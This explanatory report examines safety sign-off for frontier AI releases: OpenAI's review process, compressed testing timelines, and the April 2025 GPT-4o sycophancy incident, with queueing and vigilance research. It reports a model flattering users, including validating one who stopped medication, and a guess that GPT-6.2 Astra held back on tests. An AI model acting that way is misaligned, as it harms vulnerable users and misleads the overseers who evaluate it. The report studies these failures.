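# Human review capacity and the quality of safety sign-off in frontier AI releases

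## How a frontier model release is signed off

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before a developer releases a model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities and faulty behaviour, read the results, and decide whether to release it. Safety sign-off is the recorded decision by named people that a model may move to its next stage or be released. A release gate is a point the model may not pass until a specified review is complete. With each major release, developers usually publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

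All of this takes qualified reviewers' time. Review capacity is the number of hours a developer's qualified reviewers can spend on safety review in a given period. If the pace of releases grows faster than this capacity, reviewers must either delay a release or examine less of the evidence, and outsiders notice a delay more easily than a less thorough review. Developers publish little about how often their reviewers err, so much of what researchers know about judgement under heavy workloads comes from other occupations, including radar operation, hospital medicine and drug review, which resemble safety review only in some respects.

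### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that improves the model itself). For each area, OpenAI has defined in advance the levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It then needs adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of threat, and it then needs safeguards even during development.

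OpenAI is revising this policy, as it announced in August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the existing document dates to 2023. OpenAI still applied the same thresholds to the models it released in November 2026.

GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI introduced in September 2026, shows how the steps fit together. Testing begins with what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests that serve as proxies for a dangerous ability. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could extract, testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools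 and work in steps). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because later users may find better ways to draw out the same ability.

Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group may find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold. It may also ask for a "deep dive", meaning evidence that is slower and more expensive to gather, such as laboratory studies, external tests, or red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model do harm.

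Automated results did not immediately settle whether Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* disclosed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule this out, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. This meant that, given suitable tools and access, it could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

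Once a model crosses a threshold, the review moves from what the model can do to whether its safeguards are good enough. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to specific safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose different conditions, such as restricted access. For example, OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but to open its most advanced cybersecurity functions at first only to a group of testers.

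The group advises "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and which makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It may decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in the company's word, "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board of directors oversees leadership and can demand reports and review decisions, but the power to reverse a decision or order a different course rests with the full board. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union, also requires staff to document why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold.

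Other developers divide the work differently. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to release a model, under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's governance bodies make the decision and judge whether the safety case is adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

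Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks sets a minimum period for the Safety Advisory Group's review, a number of reviewers, or a rule about how much of the underlying evidence members must read. Leadership is responsible for resourcing the process, but the company doesn't specify a level of resources. The fast track is for dangers that develop suddenly, not for approaching launch dates. OpenAI therefore defines the release gate well without specifying how much attention reviewers must give each decision. It has since begun to describe earlier reviews, during training, but these draw on many of the same people's time.

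### Spotting faults, weighing evidence and deciding

The word "review" covers three tasks in this chain, and they strain people in different ways.

Fault-spotting means finding what is wrong with a model's outputs, such as a usable step towards a weapon, a false claim of having finished a job, or an attempt to get around a restriction. There can be a very large number of outputs to check. For Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding tool, Codex, and counted how often the model's behaviour raised flags. At five minutes per task, one person would need 4,500 hours to read them all. Software therefore has to sort the outputs first, and human reviewers depend on what it selects.

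Judging whether the evidence is sufficient is a different kind of work, since there may be no faulty output to find. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, and the blogger thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the biological test results in its system card conflicted. Scores on OpenAI's own tests at the High level had fallen slightly, but Sequitur Research, an outside assessor, found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside assessor, found some gains and some losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. The blogger's best guess, one of several possible explanations, was that the model may have recognised the tests and held back. A reviewer has to interpret such results before relying on them, which requires methodological knowledge and time to investigate why they differ.

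The decision to release or hold a model also depends on considerations outside the test results, such as what competitors have already released, which customers would get access, and what a delay would cost. One executive makes the decision, perhaps in an afternoon. But the executive relies on earlier work, and has little chance of discovering from a summary that a tester overlooked a transcript or that the advisory group accepted a weak test as adequate.

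Late changes to a model complicate all three tasks. After the GPT-6.2 launch, early testers complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks before finishing them. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported that OpenAI believed some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements. They were product testers, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's safety staff also worked from an older version. But the episode shows how a reviewer can accurately assess a model that then changes before release. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring new reports when a change makes the existing ones no longer reasonably applicable, though someone must still find time to judge whether a change has that effect.

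### The pace of releases

OpenAI made at least eight main releases between August 2025 and late November 2026, if each new version number in the general-purpose GPT line counts once, dated from when anyone outside the company first gets access. This count excludes later updates, additional sizes of the same version, and models built for one field, such as cybersecurity.

| Version | First models released | First access |
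|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | Instant, Thinking | 11 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 | Thinking | early 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | Sol, Terra, Luna | by the end of June 2026 |
| GPT-6 | Astra | September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 | Sol | autumn 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 | Astra, Sol | 17 November 2026 |

The rule affects several entries in the list. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government. Counting only full public launches would give it a later date. GPT-6.1 is on the list because of Sol, a cheaper model than the flagship. The final date comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

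Eight releases in about fifteen months means an average gap of at most nine to ten weeks. Releases came faster in the autumn of 2026, with three version numbers in the eleven weeks after 1 September, or one about every five and a half weeks. Counting every named model of the GPT-6 generation gives at least eight in the same eleven weeks: three under the number 6, two under 6.1, two under 6.2, and GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates to 5 November. OpenAI's list of system cards, *Deployment safety*, also includes separate October updates for models already on sale.

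Not every launch needs a full review. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can reuse safeguards from one release to the next, and it expects most deployments to need few new ones. A smaller model derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This exemption now applies much less widely. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in two areas, and both GPT-6.2 models are Critical in cybersecurity, so models derived from any of them do not qualify.

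The paperwork has grown as well. Page counts are hard to compare because OpenAI publishes some cards as web pages and others as addenda to earlier cards, but the contents give some idea of the growth. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied GPT-5.2, described the approach to safety as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The GPT-6.2 card, published eleven months later, has subsections five levels deep, as thezvi describes it. It includes results from at least four outside assessors, five separate tests of AI self-improvement, and an analysis of how a model might corrupt the research on which later safety decisions rest. Readers learn much more about the model from this card, but the reviewers who approved the release had to absorb at least as much material. Some of it was new to them because GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model that OpenAI released at the High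 threshold for self-improvement.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it could deploy better models more often than before, and so needed evaluations that could keep up, with periodic deeper checks to validate them. This is a reasonable response, since automated tests take few human hours. But it reduces the work of finding faults far more than the work of judging whether the tests measured the right thing.

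### What a faster schedule does to a review team

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks includes reviewer numbers or hours, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a developer has six safety reviewers, each with 30 usable hours a week after meetings and other duties, for a total of 180 hours a week. If a full review of one release takes 900 hours, it will occupy the whole team for five weeks.

With one release every eight weeks, the team has 1,440 hours for a 900-hour job and is 62.5% busy. With one every four weeks, it has only 720 hours, so the job would take 125% of its time. If the developer keeps to the release date, the reviewers can do only 80% of the planned work. (In 2024 OpenAI reportedly compressed its testing of GPT-4o into a single week.) If the developer keeps the full depth of review, each release adds 180 hours to the backlog, and after three releases the team is three weeks behind.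 The developer could also hire, but getting back to 62.5% would take a team of twelve, with every new reviewer able to do the job from the day they arrive.

Trouble starts well before 100%. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for the average time that a job waits before anyone begins work on it:

waiting time = service time × u / (1 − u)

The service time is the average time a job takes once work has begun, and u is the share of time the team is busy. As u approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. Suppose the invented team's 900 hours arrive as many separate jobs, each taking the team half a working day.

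| One release every | Busy share (u) | Average wait for a half-day job |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 62.5% | 0.8 days |
| 6 weeks | 83% | 2.5 days |
| 5.5 weeks | 91% | 5 days |
| 4 weeks | 125% | no limit; the backlog keeps growing |

Between the first row and the third, the workload rises by less than half and the wait becomes six times as long. The formula assumes that jobs arrive at random, that the time they take also varies randomly, and that the team handles them one at a time in order of arrival. Planned releases do not meet these assumptions. If every review took exactly five weeks and a new one arrived exactly every eight, none would wait. The formula better suits unplanned work, such as an odd test result that someone must explain, a late change to the model, or a warning from an outside tester. These jobs are also the most likely to turn up bad news, and on a crowded schedule they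 wait longest just before launch.

### Measuring a reviewer's errors

Hours don't measure how good the judgements are. Researchers in many fields measure that with signal detection theory, which applies wherever a person must decide, item by item, whether something is present or absent. When a reviewer checks items for faults, the hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer reports, and the miss rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer lets pass. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly reports as faulty.

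From these rates researchers calculate two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), expresses how well the reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero. The decision criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before reporting a fault. It equals −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to report faults and negative when the reviewer reports them readily. Both formulas rest on the assumption that the evidence for faulty and for sound items follows two bell curves of equal width.

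In another invented example, a reviewer reads 100 faulty and 100 sound transcripts, first when rested and later under pressure. The pressure could have either of two effects.

| Reviewer's state | Hits | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80 | 20 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Under pressure, more reluctant to report | 60 | 40 | 8 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Under pressure, less able to tell | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1.09 | 0.29 |

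Misses double in both cases, so a manager who looked only at the miss rate could not tell them apart. The reluctant reviewer still recognizes faults almost as well as before but has become less willing to report them, perhaps because each report now threatens a launch date. Clearer rules on when to report could correct that, but they would do little for the reviewer whose ability to distinguish faults has declined. That reviewer needs rest, time or better tools.

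The same distinction applies, more loosely, to verdicts on a whole model. Under its governance framework, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, which amounts to a low criterion. The company accepts some false alarms, meaning safeguards that may prove unnecessary, in return for fewer misses. The August notice about Astra followed this logic. Another provision works in the opposite direction by requiring the Safety Advisory Group to strive for recommendations that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

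Calculating either quantity requires knowing which items were really faulty. Radar trainers can insert false targets and count how many an operator finds. OpenAI's framework suggests a similar test for user monitoring, in which testers would probe how much harmful activity each review mechanism catches, but it contains no such test for the people who approve a release. A fault they miss comes to light only if it later appears in use.

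## OpenAI's shortened tests and the GPT-4o update, 2024–2025

Most of what outsiders know about time pressure on OpenAI's safety reviewers comes from employees and testers who spoke to journalists in 2024 and 2025. They described tests that had once taken months and now took days. OpenAI itself gave the other detailed account from this period, after releasing a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some testers had sensed before the release that something was wrong with the model, but OpenAI went ahead.

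### From six months to a few days

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, became the standard of comparison for later models. Testers had six months to examine it, according to sources in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025) reproduces most of that article, including a GPT-4 tester's remark that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

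OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* describes more than six months of work to make GPT-4 safer after training. This was not six months of full-time testing, because the work included correcting faults as well as looking for them, and the outside experts worked part-time. The Financial Times (2023), which spoke to more than a dozen of these experts, reported that each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months.

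Forty hours fits into one working week, so a short test period can in principle include as much work as each of these experts did. But it leaves no time between sessions for testers to compare notes, think of a new approach, or try again after the developer has changed the model. The discovery at two months suggests that this time is useful, but it is one person's recollection. Without knowing which capabilities were involved or how many hours of testing came before, it is hard to judge whether a larger team could have found them in a week.

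GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, was the company's first big opportunity to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In July the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The report relied mainly on three anonymous sources. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

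Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, put the period at nine days, with teams working more than 20 hours a day. Their sources, also anonymous, said OpenAI set the deadline because it wanted to show GPT-4o the day before Google was due to present new AI features on 14 May. Safety staff pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she told them the date could not change.

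The schedule also left less time to review the results. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Washington Post that staff had warned the Safety Advisory Group it would have limited time for its analysis. The amount of time the group actually had is not public.

The same representative described preparations that make the week look less reckless. In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. The team also rehearsed the evaluations and put human evaluators in several cities on standby, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The early party invitations do not show that OpenAI meant to ignore the results, since it had a tested substitute. The representative thought a week was enough to complete the tests, but he conceded that the timing had been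 "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. A company spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

Kahn and colleagues' sources gave a less favourable account, saying that staff had not finished or verified all the testing by launch day and had relied on a preliminary assessment that the model was safe. Later, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do something. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium" and had said it would not release any model rated "high". The company replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests, and that its release dates depend only on its own safety and readiness processes.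 This is the only specific missed danger that these press accounts link to shortened testing. Without the test data, outsiders can't tell whether the researcher or the company was right.

Similar arguments arose over o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. According to Kahn and colleagues, some staff considered the model too inconsistent and not safe enough, but leaders overruled them, and the team that normally refines a model before launch was still refining o1 after its release. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the release and described the evaluations as rigorous. More testing time might not have changed the decision, because leaders had heard the objections and rejected them.

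By April 2025, some testers of o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week to test it. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the tests had become less thorough and that staff had too little time and too few resources to find and reduce risks. They blamed competition. OpenAI said it needed less time because it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Safety Advisory Group then found o3 below the "High" threshold in all three tracked areas, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*.

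| Model | Release | Reported period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | Access for testers, including part-time outside experts |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week, or nine days | OpenAI's own pre-launch safety evaluations |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week | Access for some testers |

The three figures measure different things, so they do not show that reviewers spent one twenty-sixth as much effort on o3 as on GPT-4. A team also works faster when it has run the same tests before, and an updated model may need less fresh investigation than a new one.

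Test periods clearly became shorter, even though most of the sources are anonymous. An OpenAI representative confirmed the one-week test period for GPT-4o, and the company acknowledged in 2025 that its timeframes had shortened. The evidence that decisions got worse is much weaker. It consists mainly of the opinions of people involved, who know the work at first hand, but people who felt rushed are more likely to contact a journalist than people who were satisfied. Three launches are too few to reveal an effect on error rates. Such an effect is easier to look for at drug regulators and patent offices, where officials decide thousands of cases.

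### Automated tests and the work they leave to experts

On 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI published the version of its Preparedness Framework that relies on scalable evaluations to keep up with frequent releases. Staff can run these automated tests on each new version with little extra human work. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributed the faster pace of releases to advances in reasoning, which allowed OpenAI to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

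Experts then use the slower deep dives to check that these tests measure the right things. Suppose an automated test scores a model's answers to written questions about a laboratory procedure. In a deep dive, people with little training might attempt the procedure itself, with and without the model's help. If the help makes no difference, high scores on the written questions overstate the danger. If people succeed only with the model's help even though its written scores were low, the automated test understates the danger.

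This arrangement saves time only if experts do not repeat the deep dive for every release. Reviewers of a new model may therefore depend on an expert check of an older one, and have to judge whether it still applies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepted OpenAI's view that a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, but objected that the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound. To release a model without extra safeguards, reviewers need confidence that it cannot do much more than the tests found, and a low score on a quick test gives them little. The person who recalled discoveries two months into GPT-4's testing was describing this gap between what tests find early on and what a model can do.

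Some of the most demanding tests are hard to automate. OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models, for instance by fine-tuning one (training it further) on virology data to see whether it could help make a virus more transmissible. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. Such work requires outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that without these tests companies could be underestimating the worst risks of their models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning tests and that it was confident in its methods. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* pointed out that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, included a fine-tuning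 result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

Former staff also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, and then released a later version. One former technical employee called it "bad practice" to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models.

According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the company ran most evaluations on the version it launched, but carried out red-teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants on a near-final checkpoint. It decided that the conclusions from these tests still held because the underlying model was the same and the later improvements were small. The tests run on the earlier checkpoint were the ones that took up people's time. Staff can rerun an automated test after a late change, but repeating a study with human participants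 could delay the launch.

Testing on early versions of a model predates OpenAI's shortened schedules. Chemical, biological and nuclear specialists worked on early versions of GPT-4 before its release, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023). *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that surveys AI companies' safety practices, includes OpenAI's statement that outside assessors received the final launch candidates for o3 as well as early checkpoints. Access to the final version helps only if assessors have enough time to test it.

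OpenAI did take time for further human and automated tests before giving more users access to deep research, a tool that searches the web and compiles reports, according to its *Deep research system card*. However, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had first launched the tool without publishing a safety report.

### How OpenAI approved the April 2025 update

By the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in less than a year. For each update, OpenAI trains the existing model further by having it write answers, scoring them with a set of reward signals, and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes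 favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested separately, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model seeks approval at the expense of honesty or the user's interests. OpenAI reported that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

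OpenAI chose the update from several candidate versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the chosen version was called HH internally. Together, the investigation and OpenAI's own account give a fairly full picture of the evidence before release.

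| Check | Result for HH | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, using prepared questions and tasks | Generally good, including on behaviour | None measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidate versions | Mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test, which compares versions on a small share of users | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily | Could not separate helpful answers from flattering ones |
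| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off | Produced impressions without a score |

OpenAI's hands-on sessions, which it informally calls "vibe checks", are meant to catch problems that automated evaluations and user trials miss, and in this case they partly did. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

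This difference matters for judging the decision because a tester who says only that a model feels wrong gives the decision-maker little to weigh against good scores, while one who identifies sycophancy is reporting a breach of OpenAI's own rules. The Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI wrote that "we" had to decide whether to withhold the update solely because of the testers' subjective concerns, and chose to launch because trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision but did not name anyone who made it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they did not identify him or anyone else as the person who overruled the testers. Georgetown Law's unanswered questions in July 2025 included what the approval process was and who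 was accountable for it. OpenAI has not published a sign-off record with names, if it kept one.

OpenAI did not require every new version to undergo a sycophancy evaluation before release. It had researchers working on related problems, such as models that mirror their users and users who become emotionally dependent on models, but this work was not part of its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Even a poor result might not have stopped the update, because OpenAI used its existing measurements of problems such as deception more to track progress than to block launches. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds did not cover sycophancy either. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had moved persuasion, the closest category, out of the framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that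 the company no longer regarded mass manipulation as a critical risk.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. In one exchange that Georgetown Law recorded, ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

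*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, described the restored version's behaviour as more balanced. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was one of them. The review process had therefore already let through a milder form of the same fault a month earlier, without public alarm. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

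OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural faults, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when a user trial looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

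There is little outside evidence on whether OpenAI carried out these changes. According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 it had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. In August, OpenAI (2025) stated that its new model, GPT-5, was substantially less prone to sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that a test that autumn by the non-profit Common Sense Media and Stanford University psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. These results suggest that the model improved, but they don't show whether a tester's objection would now stop a release. Commercial pressure also continued. In October, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

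### Why more time might not have helped

Neither OpenAI nor the New York Times reported that the testers of HH were short of time. Another month of the same offline evaluations would have produced the same good scores, since none of them measured sycophancy. A longer user trial might have helped if people had tired of the flattery, but it might equally have strengthened the case for release. The reviewers lacked a suitable test and a rule for what to do when experts' judgments conflicted with the statistics.

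In signal detection terms, OpenAI set its decision criterion too high, requiring more evidence of a fault than hands-on testers could provide. Its promise to block launches based on testers' impressions lowers that criterion. This should reduce the number of faulty models released, but it will also delay some sound ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how many, because that would require knowing how often the same testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. One correct warning does not establish that their impressions are reliable.

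Lack of time may still have contributed at an earlier stage. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy evaluations when it released HH, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and after the rollback it decided that this work had to go faster. Staff busy approving one update after another have less time to build the tests the next one will need. No published source establishes that this happened at OpenAI in early 2025, but if it did, a longer test period for HH would have come too late to help.

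## Watching for rare faults: radar operators and screening staff

Unlike outsiders judging OpenAI's releases, psychologists can count misses exactly, because they decide in advance when a signal will appear and record whether people notice it. This research grew out of a commission Norman Mackworth took on in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their airborne radar, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts.

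### The clock test

In an experiment Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second, and had to report when it skipped a step. The task was easy, but the skips were rare. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* gives 12 in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. The lower rate agrees better with PsyToolkit, a library of psychology experiments, which puts skips at just over half a percent of all movements.

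Volunteers who watched for two hours without a break missed far more skips after the first half-hour, and their detection stayed low for the rest of the session. Researchers call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Other volunteers rested for half an hour after the first 30 minutes, and their performance recovered fully.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline in detection. One group had to listen for a telephone call while watching the clock, which made their detection worse overall. After an hour the call came, with a message urging them to try harder, and detection rose sharply. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to expect more signals then, but this made no difference to their detection.

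How much performance declines during a watch depends on the signal. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) pooled 37 studies in which people watched for simple visual signals. When the signal did not move, the decline was small and almost all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. The decline was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed partly to tired eyes. He also criticized the evidence because most researchers had given their volunteers little practice, and few had established how well people could detect the signal before the watch began.

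### Why detection falls

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that watching for signals is hard mental work that depletes attention faster than people can restore it. The rival underload account is that the work is too monotonous to occupy the mind, so attention drifts. Both accounts can explain why a break helps. Depletion more easily explains why performance often declines more when events come quickly, but the telephone call fits the underload account better, since it gave the volunteers no rest.

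Klein and Feltmate (2025) reviewed 75 years of vigilance research in *The vigilance decrement* and concluded that each theory contains some truth and that several causes often operate together. One explanation they describe is that people begin a watch expecting more signals than will appear, then report signals less readily as they learn the true rate. This explanation involves neither exhaustion nor boredom, and an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported it.

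Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether a change in the decision criterion accounts for the whole decline in detection during a watch. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that observers became more reluctant to report signals but could still tell them apart from other events. J. Mackworth and Taylor, also in 1963, found that this ability, called sensitivity, did decline. Parasuraman later offered a way to reconcile the two results. In the studies he compared, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. In his own experiment with sounds, hits and false alarms both fell in every version of the task, as they would if people had become more reluctant to report.

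A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues then suggested that loss of sensitivity was much more common than it had seemed. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity declined in the great majority of them. The average effect size was 0.71, which is fairly large by the conventions of psychology.

Thomson and colleagues later argued that many such declines in sensitivity are illusory, because people in these experiments raise so few false alarms. Suppose an observer starts with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 3. If the observer only becomes more reluctant to report a fault and the hit rate falls to 69%, the false-alarm rate should fall to 0.6%. Among 100 sound items, false alarms would drop from about two to one or none. A researcher who happens to count two both times will calculate a d′ of about 2.5 for the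 later period and wrongly report a loss of sensitivity.

To test their argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch for words naming four-legged creatures. One group also saw occasional lures, words for creatures without four legs. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers analysed all the responses together. When they compared only the targets with the lures, the decline disappeared but the growing reluctance to respond remained. Fraulini and colleagues objected to the argument's theory and methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's group ignored much of the earlier literature.

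Lapses in attention make the question harder to settle. A person who stops looking for a minute makes no correct reports and raises no false alarms, which can look in the statistics like both greater reluctance to report and lower sensitivity. When researchers re-analysed one large data set with a method that allowed for lapses, lapses replaced lower sensitivity as the explanation. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to dismiss every reported loss of sensitivity. The evidence for growing reluctance is more consistent.

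### Why people miss rare targets

People can also miss signals because they rarely see one, however long they have been working. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* compares the usual laboratory search, in which half the images contain a target, with breast screening in North America, where three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. Unlike the skip of Mackworth's pointer, a tumour in an X-ray image stays in view until the reader moves on.

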